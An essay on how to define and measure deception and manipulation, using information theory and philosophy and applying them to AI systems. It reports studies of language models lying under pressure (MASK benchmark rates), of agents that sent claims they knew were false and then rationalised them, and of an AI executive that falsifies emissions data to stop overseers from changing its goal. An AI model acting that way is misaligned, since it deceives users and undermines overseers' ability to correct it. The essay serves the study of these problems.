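The equation that connects the two views takes only a few lines to derive. Assume that the listener starts with the right odds, p(w). On hearing message m he adopts the probabilities B(w|m), while p(w|m) are the probabilities that the message warrants, which someone who knew the sender's policy could calculate. Averaged over the states that might lie behind the message, his gain in accuracy is

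Σ p(w|m) log₂ [B(w|m)/p(w)].

If we multiply and divide the fraction by p(w|m), the logarithm splits in two:

Σ p(w|m) log₂ [p(w|m)/p(w)] − Σ p(w|m) log₂ [p(w|m)/B(w|m)].

The first sum is what a listener who read the message correctly would gain from it. Its average over all the messages the sender might send is the mutual information, I(W;M). The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the warranted probabilities and the ones this listener adopted. Averaging both gives

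accuracy gain = I(W;M) − average of D(p‖B).

A divergence is never negative, so if a listener starts with the right odds, his average gain in accuracy can't exceed the information in the message. The two are equal only if he reads every message correctly. Roche and Shogenji prove the equation for that ideal listener, for whom the last term is zero, and propose it as the best interpretation of mutual information.

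Three buyers show what the last term does. In each case half the cars are sound and the buyer knows it.

| Inspector | Reliability the buyer assumes | Information in the report | Penalty for misreading | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Right 90% of the time | 99% | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Always wrong | 90% | 1 bit | 3.32 bits | −2.32 bits |

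The buyer in the second row is right to trust his inspector but trusts her too much. When she is right, he gains 0.99 bits, slightly more than the first buyer does. When she is wrong, he loses 5.64 bits, because he had given the truth only a 1% chance. If he thought she made one mistake in a thousand, his average gain would be almost zero, and he would do about as well without her. The buyer in the third row gets the most informative reports of the three but ends up with by far the worst beliefs, because he reads the reports backwards.

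How harshly we should judge the overconfident buyer depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Suppose he treats the word of an inspector who is right 90% of the time as certain. Whenever she is wrong, he gives the truth a probability of zero, so his average loss under the logarithmic rule is infinite. Under the Brier rule, his average inaccuracy is 0.20, compared with 0.18 for a buyer who trusts her correctly and 0.50 for one who never hears from her. Anyone who prefers a slightly credulous buyer to an uninformed one will find the Brier figures more sensible.

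Statisticians face the same choice when they assess forecasts. *Assessment of the quality of a prediction* (2024) explains why the true mutual information between forecasts and outcomes is a poor measure of forecast quality, and recommends an "apparent" version instead. The true version would give full marks to a forecaster who was always wrong. But it is hard to know how far to trust an estimate of the apparent version, because the scores of individual forecasts have long, lopsided tails. The second buyer's scores have this shape on a small scale, with nine small gains for every large loss.

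A message can make a listener's beliefs more accurate while making her less certain. Roche and Shogenji imagine a scientist who gives her favourite hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and four rivals 0.1 each. An experiment then makes all five equally likely. The entropy of her probabilities rises from 1.77 bits to 2.32, so she is less certain, but she has still learned something worth publishing. Judged by her new probabilities, her old ones were 0.48 bits less accurate than the new ones.

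So far the listener has started with the right odds. If he hasn't, a third term appears:

accuracy gain = I(W;M) − average of D(p‖B) + D(p‖B₀),

where B₀ stands for the probabilities he started with and the p in the last term for the true odds. The extra term is the error he brought with him, and a message can remove it without carrying any information about the car. Suppose a gloomy buyer thinks only one car in ten is sound, when in fact half are. The bribed inspector tells him "sound", as she tells everyone. He believes that she is right 90% of the time, and putting that together with his pessimism brings him to exactly 50%. He now has the correct odds, and his average gain is 0.74 bits.

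The two views disagree here. By the information criterion, the inspector has told him nothing about his car, because she would have said the same of a wreck. By the accuracy criterion, she has done him more good than an honest 90% inspector does for a buyer who already knows the market. I(W;M) measures how much credit her report deserves for what he believes about this particular car, and here it deserves none. His belief became more accurate only because two of his mistakes happened to cancel out. If he had started with the right odds, the same trust in her would have made his belief less accurate by 0.74 bits.

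### Closer to the truth than what?

Fallis and Lewis compare what the listener believes after the message with what he believed before it. The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a different baseline. He asks what the listener would have believed if the sender had sent some other message that was open to her. A message m is deceptive, in his sense, if there is an available message n such that

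B(m) = x·B(n) + (1 − x)·R,

where B(m) and B(n) are the beliefs the two messages produce, x is less than 1, and R is a set of probabilities that gives the true state no chance at all. The other message must leave the truth some probability. In words, m is deceptive if it produces the belief that n would have produced, diluted with something completely false.

The two definitions give different results in the shell game. This time the performer, who knows that the ball is under the first cup, lifts the third to show that it is empty. The player's probabilities for the three cups move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). By Fallis and Lewis's test, she is better off and nobody has misled her. But the performer could have lifted the first cup, which would have moved her to (1, 0, 0). Her actual belief is an equal mixture of that belief and the completely false belief (0, 1, 0), so by Sobel's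 definition the performer deceived her.

The definitions can also conflict in the opposite direction. A buyer might be so suspicious of inspectors that whatever his inspector says about a sound car, his probability that it is sound drops from 50% to 30%. Every report she could make misleads him relative to his prior belief. None of them deceives him by Sobel's definition, because no other report would have left him closer to the truth. Sobel cites cases like this as reasons not to use the listener's prior belief as the baseline, because doing so can make a message deceptive when the choice of message didn't affect what the listener believes, and can leave a sender with no way to avoid deception. Under his own definition, a sender always has some policy that isn't deceptive. Fallis and Lewis can answer part of this objection, since they don't think misleading someone is enough for deception.

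Sobel's baseline is useful for asking whether the sender could have done better by the listener. It also covers omissions, including silence, if saying something would have brought the listener closer to the truth. Sobel points out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, also holds that leaving out information can be deceptive. But the definition counts a great deal as deception. A doctor who gives a patient the gist of a test result when she could have gone through every figure has probably deceived him by this standard, even if he learned a lot and asked for nothing more. Fallis and Lewis would say that she kept him partly in the dark, and most people would surely not call that deception. The word fits better when the listener wanted a full answer and giving one would have been no burden to the sender.

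Sobel distinguishes deception from damage. A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to a decision that was better for him. Suppose a car is sound, and a report lowers a buyer's probability that it is sound from 90% to 80%. The report takes him away from the truth, but it does him no harm if he buys at any probability above 70%. Sobel also shows that a change in beliefs guarantees a decision at least as good for every listener, whatever he wants, if it moves his beliefs in a straight line towards certainty in the truth, reducing the probability of every false state by the same proportion. The detective's beliefs didn't move that way when she cleared Harry, because Dick became more likely as well as Tom. She could therefore become more accurate by the logarithmic rule and still arrest the wrong man.

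The choice of baseline affects what data a researcher needs to test a sender. To apply Fallis and Lewis's test, a researcher needs to know the truth and ask listeners what they think before and after the message. Sobel's test also requires a list of the other messages the sender could have sent and an estimate of what listeners would have made of each. Mutual information between state and message requires neither listeners' beliefs nor a list of alternative messages. A researcher could calculate it from a car inspector's old reports and the cars' repair records, but would not learn whether buyers understood the inspector.

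### When the truth is unknown or in dispute

All these tests require somebody to know the true state. That is easy with cups and fairly easy with cars. Researchers who test language models can arrange it by choosing the facts themselves, as they do when they measure "belief misalignment", the gap between a listener's beliefs and the facts. The true state is much harder to know when an AI system is talking to a voter about the effects of a tax.

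Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares the listener's beliefs with what she herself would think if she looked into the matter properly, rather than with the truth. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a question if she has seen all the available information that bears on it and has had enough time to think it over. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one way to measure this distance.

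For example, a woman thinks it 50% likely that a new tax will raise rents. If she read everything public on the subject and took her time, she would settle on 70%. A chatbot talks her up to 95%. Her divergence from her considered opinion has grown from 0.12 bits to 0.47, so the chatbot deceived her by Tarsney's standard, even if rents do go up. Measured against that outcome, she would have gained 0.93 bits. Tarsney's standard therefore penalises a persuasive system for making people surer than the evidence would make them, even when the system is right.

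The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put real people in them, or close to them. The person must have seen the public evidence, but she may not have understood it and may reason badly. The standard also doesn't refer to what an AI system believes or wants, which Tarsney considers too controversial to base a rule on. It does cover literally true statements, and one of his examples is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise everyone's taxes.

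Tarsney chose the listener's own considered opinion as his standard partly to rule out paternalism. He doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which conclusions are justified and steer everyone towards them. An AI system designed to make people's beliefs fit the evidence might, for example, hide the side effects of vaccines so that more people would reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney's standard forbids this if the listener would still distrust vaccines after reading everything. But if she would come to trust them, hiding the side effects moves her towards her considered opinion on whether vaccines are safe, and by his standard it deceives her only on the separate question of what the side effects are.

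A worse difficulty concerns new information. Tarsney counts information as available if humanity as a whole can access it, for instance on the public internet. Suppose an inspector discovers a crack in an axle that no record mentions. A buyer who had read every public document about the car would still be at 50%, and her truthful warning lowers him to 10%. Taken literally, the definition makes her warning deceptive. Tarsney could reply that the warning becomes part of the available information once she gives it. But then the buyer in semi-ideal conditions has to decide whether to believe her, and any lie that he would still believe after checking everything else will meet the standard. When only the sender knows the facts, it seems that her message has to be judged against the actual condition of the car.

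Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects instead that definitions like Tarsney's are based only on behaviour and its effects, so they group comparatively simple and less dangerous cases with the strategic deception that could cause large-scale harm. Tarsney would accept that description of his standard. He argues that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

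Measuring deception Tarsney's way requires three sets of beliefs: what people think at first, what they think after reading the AI system's output, and what they endorse after examining the evidence at length. The third takes the most work to obtain. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce any number of modified versions, each needing the same evaluation. He concludes that this is not remotely realistic at scale and that other AI systems will have to do much of the checking. People would still have to carry out enough careful inquiries to train those systems, but perhaps only once for each generation of models.

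## Views that look to the sender's beliefs and aims

Sender-based views of legitimate influence start from complaints about what the sender believed or intended. For example, a buyer who learns that his car inspector took a bribe may complain that she expected to mislead him, or that she chose her words for a reason unrelated to helping him judge the car. He has a complaint even if the car turns out to be sound.

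### Deception as expected misinformation

One forum post defines deception as misinformation on expectation, and gives the definition in two versions. In the first, a sender deceives a listener if she expects her message to move his picture of the world further from her own. Let S(w) be the probabilities she gives to the possible states, B₀(w) the probabilities she thinks he holds before the message, and B(w) those she thinks he will hold afterwards. The message is deceptive if, averaged over her guesses about him,

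D(S‖B) > D(S‖B₀).

In the second version, she deceives him if she expects the message to make the truth more surprising to him:

average of −log₂ B(w) > average of −log₂ B₀(w),

where the averages run over both the states she thinks possible and the beliefs she thinks he might hold.

The two versions usually agree. If we subtract one divergence from the other, the terms that contain only her own probabilities cancel, which leaves

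Σ S(w) log₂ [B₀(w)/B(w)].

The increase in divergence between the sender's probabilities and the receiver's equals the extra surprise she expects the truth to give him. For example, an inspector has examined a car and is 90% sure it is defective. She tells a trusting buyer that it is sound, and expects his confidence that it is sound to rise from 50% to 90%. The divergence between her probabilities and his then rises from 0.53 bits to 2.54, and the surprise she expects the truth to give him rises from 1 bit to 3, so both increase by about 2 bits.

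The extra surprise is the accuracy gain with its sign reversed, calculated from the sender's probabilities instead of the facts, so luck no longer affects the verdict. If the inspector was wrong and the car is sound, the buyer has gained 0.85 bits of accuracy, but by this definition she still deceived him. An inspector who takes the bribe and never looks at the car also counts as deceiving the buyer. She doesn't know whether the car is sound, so she isn't saying anything she believes to be false, but she should expect a trusting buyer to lose 0.74 bits on average. A sincere inspector whose equipment has jammed does not count as deceiving him.

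The two versions classify a message differently when the listener understands it better than the sender does. Suppose a patient describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. There are two possible conditions, and both people think them equally likely before she speaks. She expects him to end up 95% sure of one of them, though she doesn't know which, and to be right 95% of the time. His probabilities will then diverge from hers by 1.20 bits, up from zero, so the first version counts her honest description as deception. The second version correctly counts it as informing, because she expects the truth to surprise him by only 0.29 bits on average instead of 1 bit.

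The cancellation assumes that, as far as the sender can tell, the listener's new belief is unrelated to the true state. It fails here because the patient thinks the cardiologist will probably recognise whichever condition she has. Under the first version, he should be as ignorant as she is. Anyone who passes evidence to an expert is in her position, so the second version is the better definition.

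The definition still has a problem with hostile listeners, such as the suspicious buyer whose probability that a car is sound drops from 50% to 30% when he hears "sound". An honest inspector who knows he reacts this way, and is 90% sure that the car is sound, expects her report to reduce his information about the car by 0.61 bits. The definition therefore counts her report as deception even though it is honest.

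### What the sender wants, gains and believes

Traditional accounts clear this inspector because they require intent. She foresees that her customer will misjudge the car, but that isn't why she speaks.

Intent is harder to establish in AI systems. The expectation definition requires less, since it applies to any system that models the world and what others believe, and uses both to decide what to show them. A system that chose its statements only to get people to act in some way could meet that description without aiming to mislead, but it would need some estimate of what is true. The definition doesn't apply to a recommender system that only predicts clicks, because it has no such estimate.

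Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of research on the subject, set intent aside and adapt a definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief does not match the sender's own.

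The bribed inspector who has examined the car meets all three conditions. But an inspector who calls a bad car sound only to spare its owner's feelings may gain nothing by it. In that case she doesn't deceive the buyer by this definition, even though she expects to mislead him. The third condition also requires us to know what the sender believes, so the definition doesn't avoid questions about the sender's mind. For interactions with many steps, Chen and colleagues instead compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth.

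Chen and colleagues use three signs to separate deception from ordinary error. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments can show that it changes what receivers believe and do. A language model that invents a plausible reference because it lacks the real one has made an error, even if the reference happens to impress a user. They call it deception only when the model consistently uses false references to win trust or influence decisions.

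Recent experiments show how hard it is to establish an AI system's aims. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether features that people associate with deception affect a language model's preferences. The recipient's knowledge had an effect, as did the persona and objectives in the prompt, but the experiments did not identify a deceptive objective of the model's own. When the prompt gave the model a profit-maximising persona, concealment increased even where it worked against the persona's stated objective. An observer who inferred from the concealment that the model was pursuing profit would have been wrong.

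A sender's beliefs are also hard to determine. *Trilemma* (2026) studied AI agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged that a claim was false and then sent it anyway. Of these, 18 talked themselves out of their doubt before sending the claim, and 12 ended up treating it as true. Those 12 would pass a test based on what the sender believes when it sends the message. That seems too lenient, since they had earlier recognised that the claim was false. We could use the earlier belief instead, but then we would have to judge how the sender changed its mind as well as what it now believes.

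In another version of the experiment, explicitly instructing agents to be honest made no clear difference. 28 agents made false claims with the instruction and 30 did without it. Perhaps an agent that has convinced itself of a claim sees no conflict between making the claim and following the instruction.

### Why the sender chose the message

Some influence looks wrong even though nobody has said anything false. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, because the company has not asserted anything, even implicitly. The information view can explain what is wrong with it, since the pills would be blue however strong they were,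 and so their colour carries no information about their strength.

Other cases pass all the tests considered so far. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. For two months, what he told her depended on the facts and brought her closer to the truth, as he expected. But if she later read about his plan in his diary, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her.

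Gorin explains this by saying that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything. The philosopher Claudia Mills had already observed this, but she concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that people who care only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work best. In another of his examples, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming, which most voters don't want to hear about. She finds out from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if those policies were the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes his later definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

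Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be deliberate. On his view, influence is manipulative if it serves some goal and the aim of showing the listener reasons does not explain the sender's choice of means. The goal can be a function and need not be anyone's intention. A video site's recommendation algorithm, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video for that purpose, whether or not he has any reason to watch it, Klenk can call this manipulative whatever its designers intended. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* applies the same idea to a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she does not care about it.

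The view is especially good at explaining how a choice of wording can be wrong. One of Gorin's examples is a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on his ninety-year-old patient. Hoping she will turn it down, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it rather than that 90% do, and she does turn it down. Both statements carry the same information, because anyone can work out one figure from the other. His reason for choosing the first explains what he did wrong, which the information alone can't do.

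The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts of this kind are hard to evaluate until they specify which reasons the influence should track, since reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential. Klenk admits that his criterion is hard to measure and could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He suggests comparing the method a sender chose with the one the sender would have chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons.

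This comparison gives sensible results for inspectors. An inspector who earns a bonus whenever her customers turn out to be right may care only about the money, but she passes because she would write the same reports if she wanted only to help. Green fails because different polls would have led her to argue for different policies. In practice, then, the comparison tests whether a message depends on the facts or on the sender's aim, as does dividing the message's information between the two. The man who planned the lie passes for two months and fails only if we count the lie. We could also count it under the information view by judging his whole plan and not just the messages he sent, but we would then need the same evidence of his aims that a sender-based view requires.

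### Leaving out truths that might mislead

A sender can also care about the truth and still treat the listener badly. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably take as evidence against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she avoids mentioning them.

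Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*. It has five conditions: the persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim; she sincerely believes the claim is true and justified; she knows of accurate evidence that he might count against it; she leaves that evidence out because she fears it will mislead him; and he has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out. Her motive is essential, so if Anna had left out the same facts only to avoid wasting time on a side issue, she would not have manipulated Bob.

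Anna expects Bob to end up closer to the truth, so her conduct is acceptable under the expectation definition. She also fits Klenk's description less neatly than Green does, because she gives Bob arguments she thinks are sound. Breakey argues that she still wrongs him. He has not agreed to hear a one-sided case, and her method works only because he doesn't know about it. She has put her own judgement in place of his when he was able to weigh the evidence himself. She has also interfered with his control over his own life, which includes deciding what to learn and making choices based on conclusions he has reached himself.

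Anna might answer that it matters more for Bob to be right. Breakey allows that this could justify her in a rare emergency, but good consequences don't ordinarily entitle people to override someone's consent. He adds that Bob's new belief is fragile because Bob hasn't learned how to answer the facts she hid. If he comes across them later, he may drop the belief and stop trusting her. Anna may also be wrong, since people tend to overrate their own judgement. Both risks should worry even someone who cares only about the accuracy of Bob's beliefs, because they could make his beliefs less accurate in the long run.

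The fifth condition means that whether a message manipulates depends on what the listener had reason to expect as well as on the sender's aims. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers expect salespeople to make the best case for a product. But someone whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be frank about them, and Breakey thinks manipulation becomes possible when expectations conflict in this way. Cohen quotes a similar rule for deception from the philosopher Thomas Carson, who says that withholding information can deceive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it.

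### Training an agent to ignore what the listener believes

Engineers can try to make sure that an agent has nothing to gain from changing the listener's mind, instead of working out why it chose a message. Farquhar and colleagues do this with *path-specific objectives*, their training method for delicate state.

Suppose an AI agent sells used cars for a commission of £300. A buyer starts at 50% that a car is sound. He will pay full price if his probability rises above 70%. If the agent gives up £100 of its commission as a discount, he will buy at any probability above 45%. The agent could also praise the car, which would bring him to 90%, or spend £20 on an inspection that is right 90% of the time and tell him the result. With the buyer's belief as the protected variable, the method works as follows:

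1. The designer draws a causal diagram and separates the buyer's belief from everything else, such as the price and the sale.
2. The designer picks a default action, here saying nothing about the car's condition.
3. The designer estimates what the buyer would believe after the default action, which is 50%.
4. For each action the agent might take, a simulation works out the reward as if the buyer's belief were still 50%, while letting the action affect everything else.
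5. Training teaches the agent to choose the action with the highest simulated reward.

The agent maximises U(a, B_ā) instead of U(a, B_a), where U is the reward, a is the agent's action, ā is the default action, and B_a and B_ā are the beliefs that follow from a and ā respectively.

| Action | Average reward in ordinary training | Average reward with belief held at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | £0 | £0 |
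| Praise the car | £300 | £0 |
| Offer the discount | £200 | £200 |
| Inspect the car and report the result | £130 | −£20 |

With ordinary training, the agent learns to praise every car, but with the path-specific objective it learns to offer the discount, because praise affects the sale only through the buyer's belief.

The third step is the hardest. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a policy the designer trusts, using a rule for how the protected variable normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on what the agent does, or the incentive will return. Experiments alone generally can't identify effects that build up over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what to protect is a complicated ethical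 choice.

The agent can still respond to a protected variable that has changed for other reasons. In one demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into a river. With the person's position protected, the agent takes the long path, unless he ends up in the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, the sales agent would charge full price to a buyer who had already heard from a neighbour that the car was sound.

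A system can still influence its users after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Protecting users' preferences slowed the drift in their tastes with little loss of accuracy. Their tastes still drifted, though, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. But they also consider a user who is most interested in the material that would radicalise him. A system that only tried to interest him would push his beliefs in a harmful direction without gaining anything from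 the change.

### Can such an agent teach?

The method also removes the agent's reason to report honestly, as the last row of the table shows. Because the buyer's belief is held fixed, an inspection is just an expense. A different default would not help. If the default were an honest report, the simulation would give the buyer the belief that such a report produces, no matter what the agent actually told him, so the agent would still gain nothing by being honest.

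A designer could perhaps protect only some of the listener's beliefs and leave the agent free to change the rest. Another forum post discusses this idea in an analysis of *belief tampering*, in which an agent changes the beliefs of the people who train it in ways they did not intend. Its example is an AI chief executive whose shareholders want profits, but would also want lower emissions if they learned how much the company was polluting. If the agent expects its goal to change with their wishes, it can keep its current goal by giving them false emissions data. Path-specific objectives could in principle remove this incentive. But the designer would have to separate the beliefs that need protection from those the agent can safely influence, and work out how each group affects the reward. According to the post, this is probably impossible for most beliefs because they are too closely connected.

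The car buyer's beliefs are connected in the same way. If he learns that the brakes are worn, he will also revise what he thinks about the price, the rest of the car and the seller's honesty, so an agent can't teach him about the brakes without changing those other beliefs.

The post itself suggests two ways to try to block manipulation without dividing up beliefs. When an agent has influenced people, developers could use those people's feedback only to train a new agent, so that the first agent gains nothing from influencing them. Or a person could read a summary of how an argument is meant to change his beliefs, then decide whether to hear the argument. This assumes that the summary will sway him less than the argument would, and it would roughly double the time people have to spend. These measures might prevent some manipulation, but they don't give an agent a reason to teach.

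The best reply is that the designer can protect all of the buyer's beliefs, rather than only some, and pay the agent separately for reports that match the car's later repair record. At £100 for each correct report, guessing earns £50 on average, while inspecting the car earns £90 less the £20 cost, or £70. The agent then has a reason to find out the truth and report it, and the payment doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

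That may be enough for an inspector, but a teacher also has to make sure that people understand. An agent rewarded in this way gains nothing from using plain words or from noticing that the buyer has misread the report. To give it a reason to do either, the designer would have to reward it for what the buyer comes to believe, and would then have to decide which changes in belief deserve a reward.

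## When the sender is mistaken

The bribed inspector does wrong on all three kinds of view, but the views differ on the honest inspector whose tester is stuck on "pass". On the information view, she informs nobody. On the accuracy view, she helps the buyers whose cars happen to be sound and misleads the others. On most sender-based views, she has deceived no one, because she expected her reports to help.

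### A message carries no more than the sender's evidence

Let E stand for everything through which a car's condition can affect the inspector's report, such as test readings, odd noises and what the last owner told her. The *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;E).

Her message can't carry more information about the car than her evidence does. To prove it, we use the chain rule to split the information in the evidence and the message together in two ways:

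I(W;E) + I(W;M|E) = I(W;M) + I(W;E|M).

The car affects the message only through the evidence, so for someone who already has the evidence the message adds nothing about the car, and I(W;M|E) is zero. That leaves

I(W;M) = I(W;E) − I(W;E|M).

The last term is never negative. It is the information about the car that her evidence contains and her message leaves out.

If an inspector's only source is a tester that is right nine times in ten, she can pass on at most 0.53 bits, however honest or eloquent she is. If the tester has jammed, she has no information to pass on. The buyer can still end up knowing more than she does if he has his own evidence, as the cardiologist did when he heard his patient's symptoms.

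The theorem's limit on the message depends on the sender's evidence, not on her beliefs, so she can pass on evidence that she misunderstands or rejects.

### Four kinds of error

Different mistakes differently affect the information in a report and the buyer who trusts it. In the following examples, half of all cars are sound, and the buyer knows this.

Suppose first that the inspector's tester is worn and gives a wrong reading for one car in four, at random. Each of her reports then carries 0.19 bits. Because the errors are random, a buyer can't recover the lost information by studying her habits and can only get more evidence. If three inspectors with separate testers of this quality examine the car, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

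Overconfidence, by contrast, need not reduce the information in a message. An inspector who is right 90% of the time but always says she is 99% sure still provides 0.53 bits per report, because anyone who knows her record can read "99%" as "90%". Only a buyer who takes her at her word is misled. But overconfidence does destroy information when it hides the difference between good evidence and bad. Suppose she is right 99% of the time about the half of the cars she tests in her garage, and 81% of the time about the half she tests by the roadside. Her reports carry 0.61 bits on average if she tells buyers which test she used, but only 0.53 if she sounds equally sure of them all.

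An inspector may also be sincere but right only 10% of the time because her tester's wires are crossed. As with the inspector who always says the opposite of the truth, the reversal destroys no information, but a buyer who trusts her loses 2 bits on average. A defender of the information view who wants to avoid saying that she has informed him has to borrow the accuracy view's requirement that his beliefs vary in the right direction.

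Finally, the buyer may share the inspector's error. Suppose the inspector uses a popular test kit that responds only to the weather, passing every car on warm days and failing every car on cold ones. Her reports then carry 0 bits. The buyer checks the car that afternoon with his own copy of the kit and gets the same result. If he treats the two results as independent tests that are each right 90% of the time, he becomes 98.8% sure. Checking therefore raises his average loss from 0.74 bits to 2.19, and neither of them can find the mistake by asking the other.

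| Error | How often she is right | Information in the report | Average gain for a buyer who trusts her report | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.06 bits | Testing the same cars twice |
| Overconfident | 90%, but says 99% | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits | Comparing her stated confidence with her record |
| Reversed | 10% | 0.53 bits | −2.00 bits | Trying the tester on a few cars in known condition |
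| Shared | 50% | 0 bits | −0.74 bits | Repair records, or a different kind of test |

In every row except the second, the trusting buyer assumes she is right 90% of the time. Two people can share a worthless test, but they can also share overconfidence or a reversal, so a shared error does not necessarily reduce the information. But a shared error is harder to discover, because someone has to bring in evidence from outside the conversation.

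### Learning from people who don't believe what they say

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey invented two speakers whose statements are more accurate than their beliefs. Stella is a devoutly Christian schoolteacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her. The other speaker is a consistent liar who also consistently misperceives animals. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse, then lies and says it was a deer. Her two faults cancel out, so her statements about animals are nearly always true.

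Philosophy Now's review of Lackey's *Learning from Words* contrasts two accounts of how people learn from others. On the dominant "belief view", a hearer learns from the speaker's beliefs, which words only express. On Lackey's "statement view", the hearer learns by understanding and accepting the words themselves. Zimmerman (2008), who also reviewed the book, thinks she succeeds in showing that people can gain knowledge from speakers who don't believe what they are saying. The statements must be reliable, safe (they could not easily have been false) and sensitive (the speaker would not have made them if they had been false). An experimenter who sabotages a car to see whether the report changes is testing something close to sensitivity.

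On the information view, both speakers inform. Stella would reject evolution whatever biologists had found, so her belief carries no information about evolution. But her lessons follow a textbook that does depend on what biologists found. The facts reach her pupils through the textbook and her lessons rather than through her belief, so her belief doesn't limit what they can learn.

The liar's belief lies between the world and her statement. Suppose deer and horses are equally common, she mistakes one for the other 95% of the time, and she misreports what she thinks she saw 95% of the time. Her beliefs are right in 5% of cases and carry 0.71 bits of information about the animal. Her statements are right in 90.5% of cases and carry 0.55 bits. Lying loses some of the information, as the data-processing inequality requires, but makes her statements far more accurate than her beliefs. The inequality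 prevents her statements from carrying more information about the animal than her beliefs do, but it doesn't limit how often the statements are right.

Carter and Nickel report in *On Testimony and Transmission* that, according to critics, Stella's case doesn't refute the idea that knowledge passes from a knower to a hearer, because whoever taught Stella about evolution did know it was true. The inequality gives the critics some support, since the information must have come from somewhere. But the source need not be a person who knows. Nobody saw the deer before the liar did, and she thought it was a horse. The critics could reply that her hearer is only using her as an instrument, like a driver reading a petrol gauge. But the hearer knows nothing about her peculiar faults and is taking her word for it.

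Stella is a harder case for sender-based views. Suppose she is 95% sure that evolution is false, and expects her lessons to raise her pupils' confidence in it from 50% to 90%. By her own probabilities, the lessons will increase the pupils' expected surprise at the truth by 2.16 bits. If deception is expected misinformation, she deceives them. That seems wrong, because everyone knows that teachers teach the syllabus. A defender could reply that Stella is reporting what biologists think, which she doesn't doubt.

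The same defence won't work for the liar, who wants her hearer to believe something false. A sender-based view can treat her as someone who tried to deceive him and failed, and he could reasonably resent the attempt even though he now knows there is a deer. He also has a practical reason to care about her intent, because if a surgeon corrected her perception and she kept lying, her statements would be true only 5% of the time. Anyone who plans to ask her again should want to know why they have been true so far.

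### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

Researchers who test language models face a similar problem. Suppose one model's beliefs about yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time and it reports its beliefs faithfully 95% of the time, while another's are right 95% of the time and it reports them faithfully 80% of the time. If the errors and lies occur at random, each model's answers are right 77% of the time and carry 0.22 bits each. Both models inform a user equally well, but more training on facts would help the first much more, since the second mainly needs to report its beliefs more faithfully.

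Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish inaccuracy, which is holding a false belief, from lying, which is making a statement that differs from one's belief and intending someone to accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A separate prompt puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. Another language model then works out what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the statement with the belief and the belief with the truth.

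Ren and colleagues tested whether 30 models stayed truthful under pressure. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Highly capable models tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases, but none of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46%. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

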